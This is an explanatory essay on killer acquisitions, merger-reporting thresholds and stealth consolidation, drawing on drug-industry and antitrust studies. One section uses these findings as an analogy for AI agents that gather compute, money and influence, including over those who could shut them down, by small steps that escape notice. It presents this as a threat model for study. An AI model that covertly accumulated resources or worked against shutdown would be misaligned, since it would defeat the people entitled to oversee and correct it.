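# Killer acquisitions, unreported mergers and the covert gathering of resources by AI

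## Merger review, reporting thresholds and the question they raise about AI

A merger brings two firms under common control. Competition authorities let most mergers through. Economists have traditionally thought well of one common kind, in which a large firm buys a small inventive one, because the buyer may be better at exploiting the invention. Authorities worry most about horizontal mergers, in which a firm buys a direct competitor. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, the economist Thomas Wollmann examined more than 123,000 deals for US companies announced between 1994 and 2011. He classed about a third of them as horizontal, using the rough test of whether the buyer and target had the same main industry code.

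A horizontal merger can create market power, which is a firm's ability to keep prices above, or quality below, what competition would allow. If a town has two dialysis clinics under separate owners, a clinic that cuts corners loses patients to the other. If one owner buys both, patients have nowhere else nearby to go, and the penalty for cutting corners mostly disappears. Quality can therefore fall even if prices don't change. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, sets most dialysis prices, so clinics compete on quality. Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* therefore looked for harm from dialysis mergers in hospital admissions and deaths.

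In the US, Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids an acquisition whose effect may be to lessen competition substantially or to tend to create a monopoly. The word "may" means that authorities are supposed to act on a forecast, before the harm occurs. To do that, they need to be able to tell dangerous mergers from harmless ones and to hear about them in time.

### Measuring concentration

The usual first test is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage market shares of the firms in a market. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100 squared), and five equal firms score 2,000.

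Suppose two firms with market shares of *a* and *b* percent merge. Before the deal, they contribute *a*² + *b*² to the index. Afterwards, if the combined firm keeps all their customers, it contributes (*a* + *b*)², which is *a*² + *b*² + 2*ab*. The other firms' shares are unchanged, so the merger raises the index by 2*ab*. A merger between two of ten equal firms raises it by 2 × 10 × 10 = 200 points, and a merger between two of three equal firms raises it by about 2,200.

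Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, US authorities presume a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or gives the merged firm a share of more than 30%. The firms can rebut the presumption. In the ten-firm market, a merger of two equal firms adds more than 100 points but leaves the index at 1,200 and the merged firm's share at 20%, so no presumption arises. In the three-firm market, the merger meets both versions of the test by a wide margin.

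These quantities are all based on market shares rather than dollar amounts, so a merger with a very low price can still cause a very large increase in HHI.

### Midnight mergers and the HSR Act

Before 1976, almost all merger review in the United States took place after the deal had closed, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *review of consummated mergers* (2020). Firms knew this and carried out "midnight mergers", combining quickly and quietly and hoping that the two businesses would be too entangled to separate by the time the government found out.

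Congress kept returning to the El Paso Natural Gas case. El Paso, the only supplier of natural gas to California, bought Pacific Northwest Pipeline, which had surplus gas and wanted to sell it there. The Justice Department sued, and after seven years the Supreme Court ordered El Paso to give up the purchase "without delay". That took another ten years. Baer (1996) cited an estimate that El Paso made a profit of $10 million from the illegal purchase for each year it held on. William Baer was speaking on the law's twentieth anniversary as head of the Bureau of Competition at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares merger enforcement with the Justice Department, so he was hardly a neutral judge of the law. According to figures he collected, the government challenged 167 mergers between 1956 and 1971 but sought a preliminary injunction, a court order to hold the deal while the case went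 on, in only 50 of them.

Part of the gap reflects slowness rather than secrecy. Baer took it to mean that the authorities had failed to detect close to 70% of the problem mergers in time, but by his own account they sometimes knew a deal was coming and could not assemble a case before it closed. However, the 167 cases include only mergers that the government eventually found and chose to fight, and nobody knows how many it missed altogether.

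The government also gained little from winning late. It won about 90% of its merger cases in roughly this period, but the economist Kenneth Elzinga, in a study that Baer cites, judged the remedy unsuccessful or deficient in 90% of the cases he covered. In three of the four cases with an adequate remedy, the government had stopped the merger before completion. After completion, the buyer replaces managers, merges sales teams and sells off plant, so a court cannot easily put the acquired firm back together, a task lawyers call unscrambling the eggs.

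The FTC had tried its own notification scheme in 1969, but it did little good because the agency had no power to make merging firms wait. They could announce a deal and close it while the staff were still reviewing it.

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Antitrust Improvements Act of 1976 (HSR Act), as now codified in *Title 15* of the U.S. Code, requires both parties to a large enough merger to notify the FTC and the Justice Department and then wait 30 days (15 for a cash tender offer) before completing it. During that time, either agency can demand more documents, which practitioners call a second request. The firms then cannot close until they have responded and a further period, normally up to 30 days, has ended. Because firms must now wait to close, they want the investigation to end quickly, whereas firms that had already closed their deals gained from prolonging it.

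Baer's favourite illustration was another gas case, Questar's 1995 attempt to buy half of Kern River. Questar had the only pipeline serving Salt Lake City, and Kern River was the one company that might have competed with it. FTC staff found that Questar had already been cutting prices for some large customers to stop them switching. The agency authorised a court action, and the parties dropped the deal within months.

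Premerger notification requires firms to report a deal and then wait, but the agencies review nearly all reported deals only briefly and take no action. Mondaq's *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity And Divergence Under Second Trump Administration* states that firms reported roughly 2,000 transactions in fiscal year 2025 and the agencies issued 41 second requests, about 2% of the total.

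### What the threshold changes and what it leaves alone

Congress exempted most mergers from reporting from the start. Wollmann reads the debates as showing that legislators thought only very large mergers could hurt competition enough to deserve scrutiny. The notification threshold is the size below which firms need not report a merger. An exempt merger is one that firms need not report, usually because it falls below that threshold.

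The original line lay at $10 million to $15 million, depending on whether one counts the target's assets or the price. In 2001 an amendment raised it to $50 million, a change that the American Economic Association's *Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (2019) singles out as the most important in practice of several made at the time. Since 2005 the line has risen with gross national product. The FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act* (2026) put it at $133.9 million from 17 February 2026. (The notice lists $50 million as the "original" threshold, which is the level of 2001 and not that of 1976.)

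That figure is the lower of two thresholds. For deals worth between $133.9 million and $535.5 million, firms must report only if, broadly, one side has sales or assets of at least $267.8 million and the other at least $26.8 million. Above $535.5 million, the size of the parties does not matter. Wollmann adds that the higher threshold may apply when a target's assets are mostly patents, trade secrets and other intellectual property that does not appear on its balance sheet. That threshold was $404 million in 2022, and a good many promising start-ups would sell for less.

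The statute's size test adds up everything the buyer would hold of the acquired firm, but it does not combine purchases from different sellers. A chain that buys twenty clinics from twenty unrelated owners makes twenty separate deals, and if each is below the reporting threshold, it reports none of them.

Dialysis shows how badly a dollar threshold can fit a market. The US industry is worth about $100 billion, but patients need treatment several times a week, so they go to clinics close to home. A local market may consist of two clinics worth $3 million to $5 million each. One could buy the other for less than a twentieth of the 2026 threshold. If they had equal shares, the purchase would raise the HHI from 5,000 to 10,000, the largest rise any single merger can produce.

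Exemption does not make such a deal legal. Wollmann notes that the HSR Act affects only whether a merger must be reported, and that the authorities are generally free to challenge any merger they learn of. Arnold & Porter points out that the authorities do bring cases against deals that nobody had to report. Even when the agencies let a reported merger pass, the statute allows them to challenge it later. An exempt merger avoids the notice and the waiting period, so the authorities must find it themselves, usually after it has closed. They were in roughly the same position with all mergers before 1976. Wollmann estimates that exemption cut the likelihood of enforcement in dialysis by about 90%.

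### Killer acquisitions and stealth consolidation

Two bodies of research deal with mergers that slip past this system. People often mention them together, but they describe different things.

Ederer, Ma and Cunningham (2021), in *Killer Acquisitions*, argued that an established firm may buy an innovative one solely to shut down its project and prevent future competition. They proposed this motive for some acquisitions, in contrast to the more favorable traditional view of such purchases. A single such deal can do harm by keeping a product from ever reaching the market.

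Stealth consolidation is Wollmann's term for the build-up of concentration through exempt mergers that each escape review. Unlike a killer acquisition, it does not require shutting anything down. The clinics stay open, often with the same staff, and the harm comes from common ownership. Sometimes a single purchase does the damage, as in the town with two clinics, but more often a chain grows through repeated purchases. Suppose one firm in a market of ten equal firms buys three others in turn. The first purchase raises the HHI from 1,000 to 1,200, and the second raises it to 1,600 and gives the buyer a share of exactly 30%. Neither meets the test for presumed illegality. The third does, because it raises the index to 2,200 and the buyer's share to 40%. But an authority that has not heard of any of the three purchases will not know that the third meets the test.

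Killer acquisitions and stealth consolidation can each happen without the other. A drug company might pay a billion dollars for a rival's experimental compound, report the deal, wait the required 30 days and then end the project. That is a killer acquisition even though the deal was reported. Regulators could not detect it from the HHI, because a product not yet on sale has a market share of zero, so the increase in the index, 2*ab*, is also zero. A funeral chain that buys its neighbours through unreported deals and runs them all as before is consolidating by stealth without ending any project. The two overlap when a buyer keeps the price of a killer acquisition below the reporting threshold, and killer acquisitions are disproportionately common just below it.

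So a deal can go unopposed because no authority hears of it, or because the authority hears of it and sees nothing wrong.

### Why this might bear on AI

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, a terminal or a payment account. While working, it may gain control of money or compute (the chips and running time used to train and operate AI systems), or gain influence over people's decisions. The worry is that it might gather more of these than anyone intended.

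An AI system might seek resources and influence even if its goal is harmless. If one agent were trying to prove theorems and another to sell shoes, extra compute would let the first try more proofs and the second test more advertisements. Money would buy both compute and advertisements. Both agents would fail if somebody switched them off halfway, so both would do better with some influence over the people who control the switch. Nearly the same means are therefore useful for two unrelated goals. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later gave it its usual name, instrumental convergence.

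The argument is about what would help an agent reach a goal, which is not enough to predict what any particular agent will do. A small, short task gives an agent little reason to gather anything. An agent that treats the limits of its permission as binding has a reason to stop at them, even when extra compute would be useful. Gathering resources also takes effort that could go into the task itself. The argument is strongest for capable systems with open-ended goals and a long time to pursue them.

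An AI system that gathers resources also risks being stopped. The people responsible for it can withdraw its passwords, freeze its accounts or shut it down, and a government can do so on a larger scale. They will probably intervene if they see it amassing resources that nobody granted it. A system that can foresee this opposition has a reason to avoid it. It could take less, ask permission, or accumulate covertly, gathering compute, money or influence without the knowledge of those entitled to stop it.

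How much an AI system could covertly accumulate depends on how visible its gains must be before somebody acts. The problem would limit itself if small gains were harmless and larger ones became conspicuous in time for people to step in. Legislators in 1976 assumed something similar about mergers, and economists have since been able to check that assumption against decades of records. The merger findings seem relevant to AI for this reason, but they can support only claims about firms, so claims about AI systems need separate evidence.

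1. Firms have gained or protected market power through deals that no authority opposed, because each deal was too small to report or did not look like a threat.
2. An AI system with any of a wide range of goals would have reason to gather compute, money or influence, and reason to avoid provoking opposition as it did so.
3. Those who could stop an AI system are placed much as a merger authority is: they act against gains that they notice and recognise as threatening, and they may overlook gains that are small or look innocent.
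4. Therefore an AI system could build up substantial power by steps that provoke no opposition, and the lack of any visible grab for resources is weak evidence that no build-up is under way.

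## Drug projects bought and shut down: the model, the data and the dispute

The main evidence for killer acquisitions comes from the drug industry, where researchers can follow a project through patent filings, clinical trials and registrations, whoever owns it. In *Killer Acquisitions*, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma modeled why a firm would buy a project only to abandon it, then looked for this behavior in the records of thousands of drugs. Later researchers have also found many competing projects that stopped after a deal, but they disagree about how often the deal was the reason.

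### Why a firm would pay to stop a project

The model has three stages. In the first, an entrepreneur has one unfinished project, which an incumbent (a firm that already sells a product of the same kind) may buy. In the second, the project's owner decides whether to pay for the rest of its development. In the third, the project succeeds or fails, and the firms with a product to sell compete on price.

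Take some invented profits, in millions of dollars:

| Outcome | Incumbent earns | Entrepreneur earns |
|---|---|---|
| The project fails or stops | 100 | 0 |
| The project succeeds and the entrepreneur still owns it | 40 | 50 |
| The project succeeds and the incumbent owns it | 120 | – |

Suppose that finishing the project costs another $20 million, that it has a 50% chance of success whoever develops it, and that an abandoned project is worth nothing. The entrepreneur goes ahead because a 50% chance of earning $50 million is worth $25 million, which leaves her an expected profit of $5 million after the development cost.

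The incumbent would not go ahead. It already earns 100, and success would add only 20 because the new drug would mostly take sales from the old one. With an even chance of success, the expected gain is 10. Economists call this weaker incentive the replacement effect, and Kenneth Arrow described it in 1962 as a reason why monopolists innovate less than newcomers.

The replacement effect explains why the incumbent would stop the project but not why it would buy it. If it doesn't buy, the entrepreneur will continue the project, and the incumbent will face an even chance of dropping from $100 million to $40 million, an expected loss of $30 million. To avoid that loss, the incumbent can pay up to $30 million to buy and stop a project that is worth $5 million to the entrepreneur and no more than that to an outside buyer without a competing drug. This motive for buying is called the efficiency effect.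 The incumbent has more at stake than the entrepreneur because a successful rival drug would cost the incumbent $60 million but earn the entrepreneur only $50 million, since competition also pushes prices down.

In general, let *p* be the chance of success, Δ the rise in the owner's profit if the project succeeds, *k* the remaining cost and *L* the scrap value. The owner continues if *p*Δ − *k* ≥ *L*. The incumbent's Δ is smaller, so it gives up at a lower remaining cost. In the example, the incumbent would pay up to $10 million to finish the project, while the entrepreneur would pay up to $25 million. A killer acquisition can happen only if the remaining cost is between those two figures. Below $10 million, the incumbent might still buy the project, but it would then finish the drug and set the prices of both drugs. Above $25 million, the entrepreneur would give up even without an acquisition.

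An incumbent may shut a project down even if its laboratories are better than the seller's. If it could raise the chance of success from 50% to 90%, its expected gain would be $18 million, still less than the cost. Society would then lose a drug that the buyer was better placed to make.

Competition does change the incumbent's decision. Suppose the incumbent has many rivals and earns only $15 million. A successful newcomer would take most of its sales from those rivals and cost the incumbent $5 million. If owning both drugs would bring the incumbent $61 million, success would add $46 million. An even chance of success is then worth $23 million, so the incumbent finishes the project. An approaching patent expiry has the same effect, because cheap generic copies will soon destroy the old drug's profits whatever the incumbent does. The model predicts that buyers will kill projects when they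 have a lot of profit to protect and expect to keep it for years.

When several incumbents could buy the project, each would prefer that another pay for it, since all of them benefit if it disappears. The three economists show that this free riding does not protect the project, and that the chance of at least one incumbent buying it rises with the number of potential buyers. If the incumbents are equally good at development, the buyer will be the one whose product is closest to the new drug.

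### Following drugs across owners

Testing the model requires tracking the same project before and after an acquisition. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma did this with Pharmaprojects, a commercial database that follows drugs from early research to launch or abandonment. Their sample included 16,015 projects started by 4,637 firms between 1989 and 2010. About 22% of the projects went through an acquisition.

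They counted a purchase as overlapping if the buyer already had a drug or project in the same therapeutic class that worked by the same mechanism. Two drugs for high blood pressure overlap only if they work the same way, for example by blocking calcium channels. They chose this narrow definition because drugs that treat one disease in different ways often complement each other. Nearly a quarter of the acquired projects overlapped with one of the buyer's own drugs or projects.

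Companies seldom announce that they have dropped a drug, so the researchers looked for evidence of activity instead of counting terminations. For each year, they checked whether a project had a new patent application, a further trial, a note that development was continuing or a similar sign of progress. The average project showed such evidence in 19.9% of years. The figure is so low because dropped projects stay in the data until the end, with no further activity. The researchers then compared how activity changed after purchase for overlapping projects and for projects whose buyers had no competing drug.

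In the paper's preferred estimate, the yearly chance that a project showed signs of continued development after purchase was 17.5% for non-overlapping projects and 13.4% for overlapping ones. The gap of 4.1 percentage points is 23.4% of the non-overlapping rate, which gives the paper's best-known result, that overlapping projects are 23.4% less likely to continue. The figure compares two yearly rates, but is easily misread as the share of projects that buyers killed.

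Several checks suggest that projects were ending rather than just slowing down. The two groups had developed at similar rates in the three years before purchase. Overlapping projects were 14.9 percentage points more likely to show no activity after the deal. When the researchers excluded projects with no later activity, the difference between the groups disappeared.

As the model predicts, the effect also appeared in markets with few launched drugs, where overlapping purchases lowered the yearly chance of activity by 6.5 percentage points, or 36% relative to non-overlapping purchases. In more competitive markets, the estimate was slightly positive and not distinguishable from zero. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of market is weaker than these estimates suggest. The difference is significant only at the 10% level for yearly activity, though it is significant at the 5%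 level for projects that never moved again. The patent result is weaker still. Overlapping projects fared better when the buyer's own patent had less than five years to run, but this effect comes from a small subsample and is large in one version of the analysis and almost zero in another.

### From a gap in development to a share of deals

The estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of acquisitions are killer acquisitions assumes that overlapping purchases are a mixture of two types. Projects bought in pure killer acquisitions have no chance of further development, and the rest have the same 17.5% chance as projects in non-overlapping purchases. If a fraction *ν* of overlapping purchases are killer acquisitions, the average development rate for overlapping purchases is (1 − *ν*) × 17.5%. Setting that equal to the observed 13.4% gives *ν* = 23.4%. Overlapping projects make up 22.7% of those acquired,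 so killer acquisitions make up 23.4% of 22.7%, or 5.3%, of all acquisitions, which is about 46 a year. If the other overlapping projects would instead have been developed at the 19.9% rate of projects that nobody bought, the estimate is 7.4%, or 63 a year.

The figure of 46 deals is inferred from the averages, given the two assumed types, and nobody identified the individual deals. Strictly, the estimate is also a share of acquired projects, so the purchase of a company with five drugs in development counts five times.

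The authors call the range conservative because it assumes that buyers who kill a project stop work on it at once and that overlap brings no technical benefit. If overlapping buyers are better at development, their successes hide some of the killing. That is fair, but the range reflects only the choice of comparison group, not sampling error. The 4.1-point gap has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the data are consistent with a true gap of about 0.4 to 7.8 points. With those limits, the same formula gives a killer share of roughly 0.5% to 10%. A different method in the paper, based on projects that had no further development, gives at least 29 killer acquisitions a year, or about 3.4%.

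Even the central estimate implies a modest effect on the industry. If overlapping projects had developed at the rate of projects that nobody bought, about 13 more a year would have continued, out of some 1,630. Patients would gain from the additional drugs and from lower prices. It is less clear whether society would gain overall, and Cunningham, Ederer and Ma leave the question open. An entrepreneur who expects an incumbent to buy her out may start projects that she otherwise wouldn't. But she gains only if the price exceeds what the project was worth on its own, and the hope of a buyout may lead her to develop a near-copy of an existing drug, because that is what an incumbent will pay most to remove.

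### Deals just below the reporting threshold

Buyers who killed projects deliberately would presumably want to avoid review by the authorities, so the researchers looked at deals near the notification threshold. They used the higher of the HSR Act's two thresholds ($200 million in 2000, adjusted since), because a young drug company usually has too few sales and assets for a smaller deal to need reporting.

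Among deals within 5% of the reporting threshold, overlapping purchases bunched just below it, while non-overlapping purchases did not. This is the paper's most direct sign of strategy, because an ordinary reason for avoiding paperwork should apply to both kinds of buyer. The result covers only drug companies, so claims of bunching in other industries need their own evidence.

The researchers then looked at what had happened to the projects by June 2017. They repeated the analysis at a false threshold, set at $150 million in 2000 and adjusted in the same way, where buyers had no legal reason to stay below it.

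| Status in 2017 | Just below real line | Just above real line | Just below false line | Just above false line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinued | 94.6% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 93.0% |
| Launched | 1.8% | 9.1% | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| Still active | 3.6% | 7.6% | 7.4% | 2.6% |
| Smallest number of projects that fits | 56 | 66 | 27 | 114 |

The projects in cheaper deals did much worse at the real line but not at the false one, which counts against the simple explanation that cheaper projects are worse.

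The last row of the table is reconstructed from the paper's percentages, which match whole numbers of projects almost exactly. The paper does not give the group sizes, only a note that the groups contain drugs acquired within 5% of the threshold. In this reconstruction, one of the 56 projects just below the real threshold launched and 53 stopped, while six of the 66 just above it launched and 55 stopped.

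The paper reports both gaps as significant at the 5% level. With groups this small, neither would be significant at that level in an exact test, because differences at least as large would occur by chance about 12% of the time for launches and 8% of the time for discontinuations. But the groups may be bigger. The printed test statistics are 2.3 for launches and 2.5 for discontinuations, while 56 and 66 projects would produce about 1.8 and 2.1, so the true groups may be multiples of these. With twice as many projects on each side, the launch gap would be two against twelve, which would be reasonably convincing.

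The comparison has two other limits. It covers all purchases near the threshold without separating the overlapping ones, so it doesn't directly show that overlapping projects just below the threshold were the ones that were shut down. It also counts each drug separately, even when several were bought in one deal. When a buyer acquires a company with four drugs and closes its laboratory, four projects stop for a single reason, and a test that treats them as independent will overstate its precision.

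The false threshold test is also less reassuring than it looks, because it could easily miss a real difference if only 27 projects lie just below that threshold. The authors say that other false thresholds give similar results, which helps somewhat. The bunching shows that buyers with competing drugs chose deals they did not have to report. There is also evidence that buyers shut down more projects after those deals, but it could rest on a handful of drugs.

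### Other reasons to drop a drug

Most drug projects fail, and a buyer may have an ordinary reason to stop one. But such a reason can explain the results only if it applies more strongly when the buyer has a competing drug.

A buyer might acquire a company with several projects, keep the best and drop those that duplicate its own. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma checked acquired companies with only one drug, where the buyer could not pick among projects. The effect was larger for these companies, at 12.1 percentage points compared with 5.0 for acquired projects generally.

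The researchers found little evidence that buyers wanted the science rather than the drug. If they did, their later projects should resemble the ones they dropped, but the similarity between molecules, measured by shared chemical fragments, barely changed after a purchase. Buyers also became no more likely to cite the target's patents.

Buyers do not seem to have made these deals to hire the target's inventors, since only 22% of them moved to the buyer. Those who moved had filed an average of 4.6 patents in the five years before the deal and filed 3.2 in the five years after it, a fall of about 30%. The fall was less than 10% for inventors who went elsewhere. The records do not link inventors to particular unfinished drugs, so it is still possible that a buyer kept the few scientists it wanted.

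Overlapping projects were not slowing down before they were bought, and they did not sell for noticeably less than others. Both findings count against the explanation that buyers were picking up failing companies cheaply for their assets. The price comparison covers only deals with a disclosed value.

A buyer misled about a drug's quality would also drop it after discovering the truth. That seems unlikely to explain the gap, because a firm with a similar drug should be harder to mislead than a firm without one.

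These replies deal fairly well with each explanation separately, but less well with the possibility that a buyer acted in good faith and then changed its mind. Such a firm buys a company because it likes the drug, then reviews the combined portfolio a few months later and realises that it would be paying for trials of a product that competes with its own. Patients lose the drug because of the replacement effect, though nobody planned it, and the yearly records would look much the same as if the buyer had intended to end the project from the start.

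### What happened when other researchers looked

The European Commission wanted to know whether individual deals could be shown to fit the pattern. *Ex-post evaluation* (Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues, 2024), a study led by the consultancy Lear, started from 6,315 transactions between 2014 and 2018. It included licences and research agreements as well as mergers, since a firm can take control of a rival's drug without buying the company. It defined a killer acquisition more broadly, as a deal whose likely "object or effect" is to end an overlapping project to the detriment of competition, so a firm could meet the definition without intending to.

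There was enough public information to identify the drugs involved in 3,193 deals. Of these, 240 brought together projects with the same medical use and mechanism. In 183 of the 240, at least one overlapping project then stopped, which the team defined as two years without activity. The team set aside cases with an apparent technical or clinical reason for stopping, such as a trial that failed to recruit patients, which left 92 deals. Experts reviewed about half of these individually and found three in which the supposedly abandoned drug was still in development, reducing the total to 89.

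The 89 deals are 37% of the 240 with an overlap and just under 3% of the 3,193 with usable information. Paul, Weiss' *Overview of the Lear Report and the DG-Comp Workshop* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, wrongly gives 37% as the share of all pharmaceutical transactions that could involve killer acquisitions.

The team could say only that the 89 deals deserved further scrutiny. It hoped to give authorities a screening tool, so it tried a statistical method that picks out the features of a deal that best predict a suspicious stop. On inspection, the deals flagged this way were no clearer than the others. The team could not establish from public records whether two drugs would really have competed for the same patients, or whether the firm would have dropped the project anyway. Buccirossi and colleagues concluded that only companies' internal documents could settle these questions.

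Ordinary mergers and acquisitions account for only 17 of the 89 cases, or 3.4 a year. *Killer Acquisitions* gives a far higher figure of 46 to 63 a year, but that estimate came from averages over projects at every stage, so the two aren't directly comparable. The Commission's study covered only projects that had reached clinical trials, and the researchers had to discard about half their deals for lack of information. More than two-thirds of the 89 cases were research agreements or licences, so an authority that looked only at mergers would miss most of the cases the researchers thought worth a second look. However, research agreements are also the deals where outsiders know least about who gained the right to stop a project.

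One case shows how hard the judgement remains even with an official investigation to draw on. When Johnson & Johnson bought the drug company Actelion in 2017, it also took a minority stake in Idorsia, which owned an insomnia drug. Johnson & Johnson was developing a similar drug with a partner, Minerva. The Commission worried that Johnson & Johnson might hold one of the two drugs back, and approved the deal only after the company agreed to limit its shareholding and influence in Idorsia. Johnson & Johnson later redirected the Minerva drug towards depression with insomnia symptoms, which an outsider counting abandoned insomnia drugs would have recorded as a suspicious stop. As Paul, Weiss recounts, the study attributed the change to commercial and technical reasons, not to the merger.

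A finding from diabetes research is harder to reconcile with the theory. In *Are M&As Spurring or Stifling Innovation?*, Malek, Seldeslachts and Veugelers (2025) traced 1,345 diabetes projects between 1997 and 2017, of which 144 changed owner. They measured overlap by mechanism, as Cunningham, Ederer and Ma had, but also compared the text of the patents behind each project to see whether buyer and target were working with similar technology.

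Most purchases came early in development. When the buyer had never done diabetes research, the project was more likely to stop than if nobody had bought it, and fewer patents followed. Such a buyer had no diabetes drug to protect, so killing competition can't have been the motive, and inexperience is a more likely cause.

Both the buyer's and the target's projects were less likely to be terminated when the buyer already sold diabetes drugs and the two sides' projects were close in both mechanism and technology. Both also went on to generate more patents. These purchases look like attempts to build on the target's work, although the replacement effect alone would have made them among the most likely to end in termination.

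The two results are partly compatible. In the model, technical benefits can outweigh the replacement effect, but the mechanism alone is not enough to tell where those benefits are large. The favourable result came from buyers that were established in diabetes but did not lead the market, and the model predicts killing mainly by firms with a lot of market power. Malek and colleagues also excluded takeovers of one large drug company by another. Still, their 144 projects all concern one disease, and dividing them by stage, experience and closeness leaves few in each group. Their study gives good reason not to treat overlap as proof of harm, but much weaker reason to think that killer acquisitions are rare.

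Al-Chanati, Cattivelli and colleagues (2025) give the most favourable account of drug mergers in *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions on pharmaceutical innovation*. All six authors work at Cornerstone Research, an economic consultancy that companies hire in competition disputes. They counted US launches rather than patents because patients benefit from drugs they can take. Of 1,144 projects acquired during development, 7.7% reached the market, compared with 3.9% of nearly 32,000 that nobody acquired. The gap narrowed when they adjusted for differences such as disease area and starting year, but acquired projects were still about 1.5 times as likely to launch.

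This comparison is biased. A firm can buy only a project that is still active, so the acquired group excludes projects that failed early, and the adjustments did not account for how far each project had progressed. *Killer Acquisitions* handles this better by comparing each project with its own past, and it finds that activity falls somewhat after a purchase even when the buyer has no competing drug.

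Al-Chanati and colleagues make a more informative comparison, between two kinds of buyer. When firms that had never launched a drug sold projects to firms that had, 9.2% of the projects reached the market, compared with only 3.3% when the buyer had never launched one either. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for each project's age at purchase. They suggest that experienced firms bring factories, knowledge of regulators and money for late trials. That is plausible, but they acknowledge that experienced firms may also be better at choosing projects.

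These findings are consistent with the killer-acquisition result, because the main comparisons do not separate buyers with a competing drug from buyers without one. Large firms could help most of the projects they buy, which would make the average look good, and still shut down some that threaten them. A merger authority has to decide on deals one at a time, and it can learn little from an average launch rate about what happens when a firm with a near-monopoly buys a close rival.

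### Why technology start-ups are harder to judge

The drug studies work because a drug is a distinct thing with a patent, a registered mechanism and a series of trials. If the trials stop, development of the drug has stopped. The results may not carry over to software, where a few very large firms have bought hundreds of start-ups and many of the products have disappeared.

A buyer can close a software product but keep most of it by moving the code into its own service and having the engineers work on the next version. Or it may have wanted only the engineers, in a deal known as an acqui-hire. In the drug data, about a fifth of inventors went to the buyer, so redeploying staff was a poor explanation for closures, but it may be the main explanation in software. A count of closed apps would include absorbed features and failed products as well as killed rivals, so a higher count would not necessarily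 mean more harm.

*Killer Acquisitions* makes no estimate for technology firms and names three obstacles to making one: weaker patent protection, the value of the target's staff and a shortage of data. A study of technology deals would need a measure of product overlap fixed before each deal. It would then have to compare how often buyers with and without a competing product shut down what they bought, and find out whether users got the same function elsewhere.

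*Killer Acquisitions* cites a 2020 study by Kamepalli, Rajan and Zingales as a first attempt to measure the harm. The study examined "kill zones", areas of business in which new ventures stop being worth funding after a technology giant has bought an entrant. The buyer can do this damage without closing anything, because the loss is in start-ups that are never founded, which are even harder to observe than abandoned drugs. Luís Cabral has warned that stricter merger rules could also discourage start-ups, by closing off a common way for founders to sell. The evidence for technology firms is too limited to support a rate like the one for drugs.

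### How much the evidence says about intent

To say that a company bought a drug project to kill it is to claim that its managers intended to shut the project down when they signed the deal. The drug studies infer this motive from patterns across many purchases and contain no statements from managers.

The case that firms buy competing drug projects to shut them down rests mainly on three patterns. First, firms seem to prefer buying projects that overlap with their own. Overlap made a purchase almost four times as likely when the researchers compared real buyers with randomly chosen firms, but the effect was only about a third as large when they compared them with firms whose pipelines were of similar size. Firms may also favour a familiar area because they can judge the science. Second, buyers tended to drop overlapping projects immediately rather than after a disappointing trial. This makes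 it less likely that they changed their minds after the purchase, though they could have done so in the first few months. Third, overlapping deals clustered among those that did not have to be reported.

The clustering is the best of the three pieces of evidence because it concerns a choice made before the purchase. But it shows a wish to avoid review, and a firm that meant to develop a competing drug might also lower its offer to avoid a slow and unpleasant investigation. The clustering suggests that firms bought projects to shut them down only when combined with the terminations, and the study does not show both in the same set of deals.

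It is therefore reasonable to believe that some drug companies have bought projects to stop them, but it is hard to tell which purchases had that purpose. By the authors' own estimate, between two-thirds and three-quarters of overlapping purchases are not killer acquisitions. Even without overlap, 71% of acquired projects showed no further activity after the deal, so inactivity alone is very little proof that a company bought a drug to stop it. Proving a single case depends on the kind of evidence that an authority can demand but a researcher usually can't, as when the FTC accused Questcor of buying the rights to Synacthen to protect its monopoly.

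Intent may matter less to a competition authority than the term "killer acquisition" suggests. The US legal test is whether a deal may lessen competition, and patients lose an abandoned drug whether its owner dropped it deliberately or through neglect. It is harder to notice that a project has been abandoned. Earlier research implies that more than 80% of drug projects fail, but companies had reported a termination for only 14% of those in the sample. For most of the others, news simply stopped. An authority that missed the purchase or allowed it would therefore usually have no later event to prompt a review.

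## Mergers too small to report: what firms did when the threshold rose

A duty to report mergers can prevent harmful ones through detection, when the authority learns of a deal in time and stops it, or through deterrence, when firms expect a challenge and never propose the deal. Case files show only detection, because a merger that nobody proposes has no file. Economists can measure deterrence only when the chance of scrutiny changes suddenly and they can observe how firms respond.

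The 2001 amendment meant that, from February of that year, US firms no longer had to report most deals worth between $15 million and $50 million. The legal test for a harmful merger stayed the same.

### Before and after 2001

Annual notifications rose by about a third in the three years before the amendment and fell by 79% in the three years after it, according to FTC figures cited in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (Kepler, Naiker and Stewart, 2023). The amendment can't account for all of that fall, because the stock-market boom had just ended and firms were doing fewer deals of every size.

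Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, dealt with this problem by making two comparisons at once. He compared newly exempt mergers, which firms would have had to report under the old threshold, with mergers still large enough to report. Within each group, he separated mergers between competitors from the rest.

Investigations of newly exempt mergers fell to almost zero, which is unsurprising because the authorities had lost their main source of information. Among these newly exempt deals, mergers between competitors rose sharply, while other mergers did not rise in the same way.

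Mergers between competitors could have become more common for several reasons, but each would have left a different pattern:

| Possible cause | Newly exempt mergers between competitors | Other newly exempt mergers | Larger mergers between competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A general wave of consolidation | Rise | No change | Rise |
| Less paperwork for small deals | Rise | Rise | No change |
| Less fear of investigation | Rise | No change | No change |

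The records fit the last row best. Wollmann concludes that effectively all of the rise in mergers was a response to reduced scrutiny, and he thinks its size suggests that the old reporting requirement had deterred a great many mergers.

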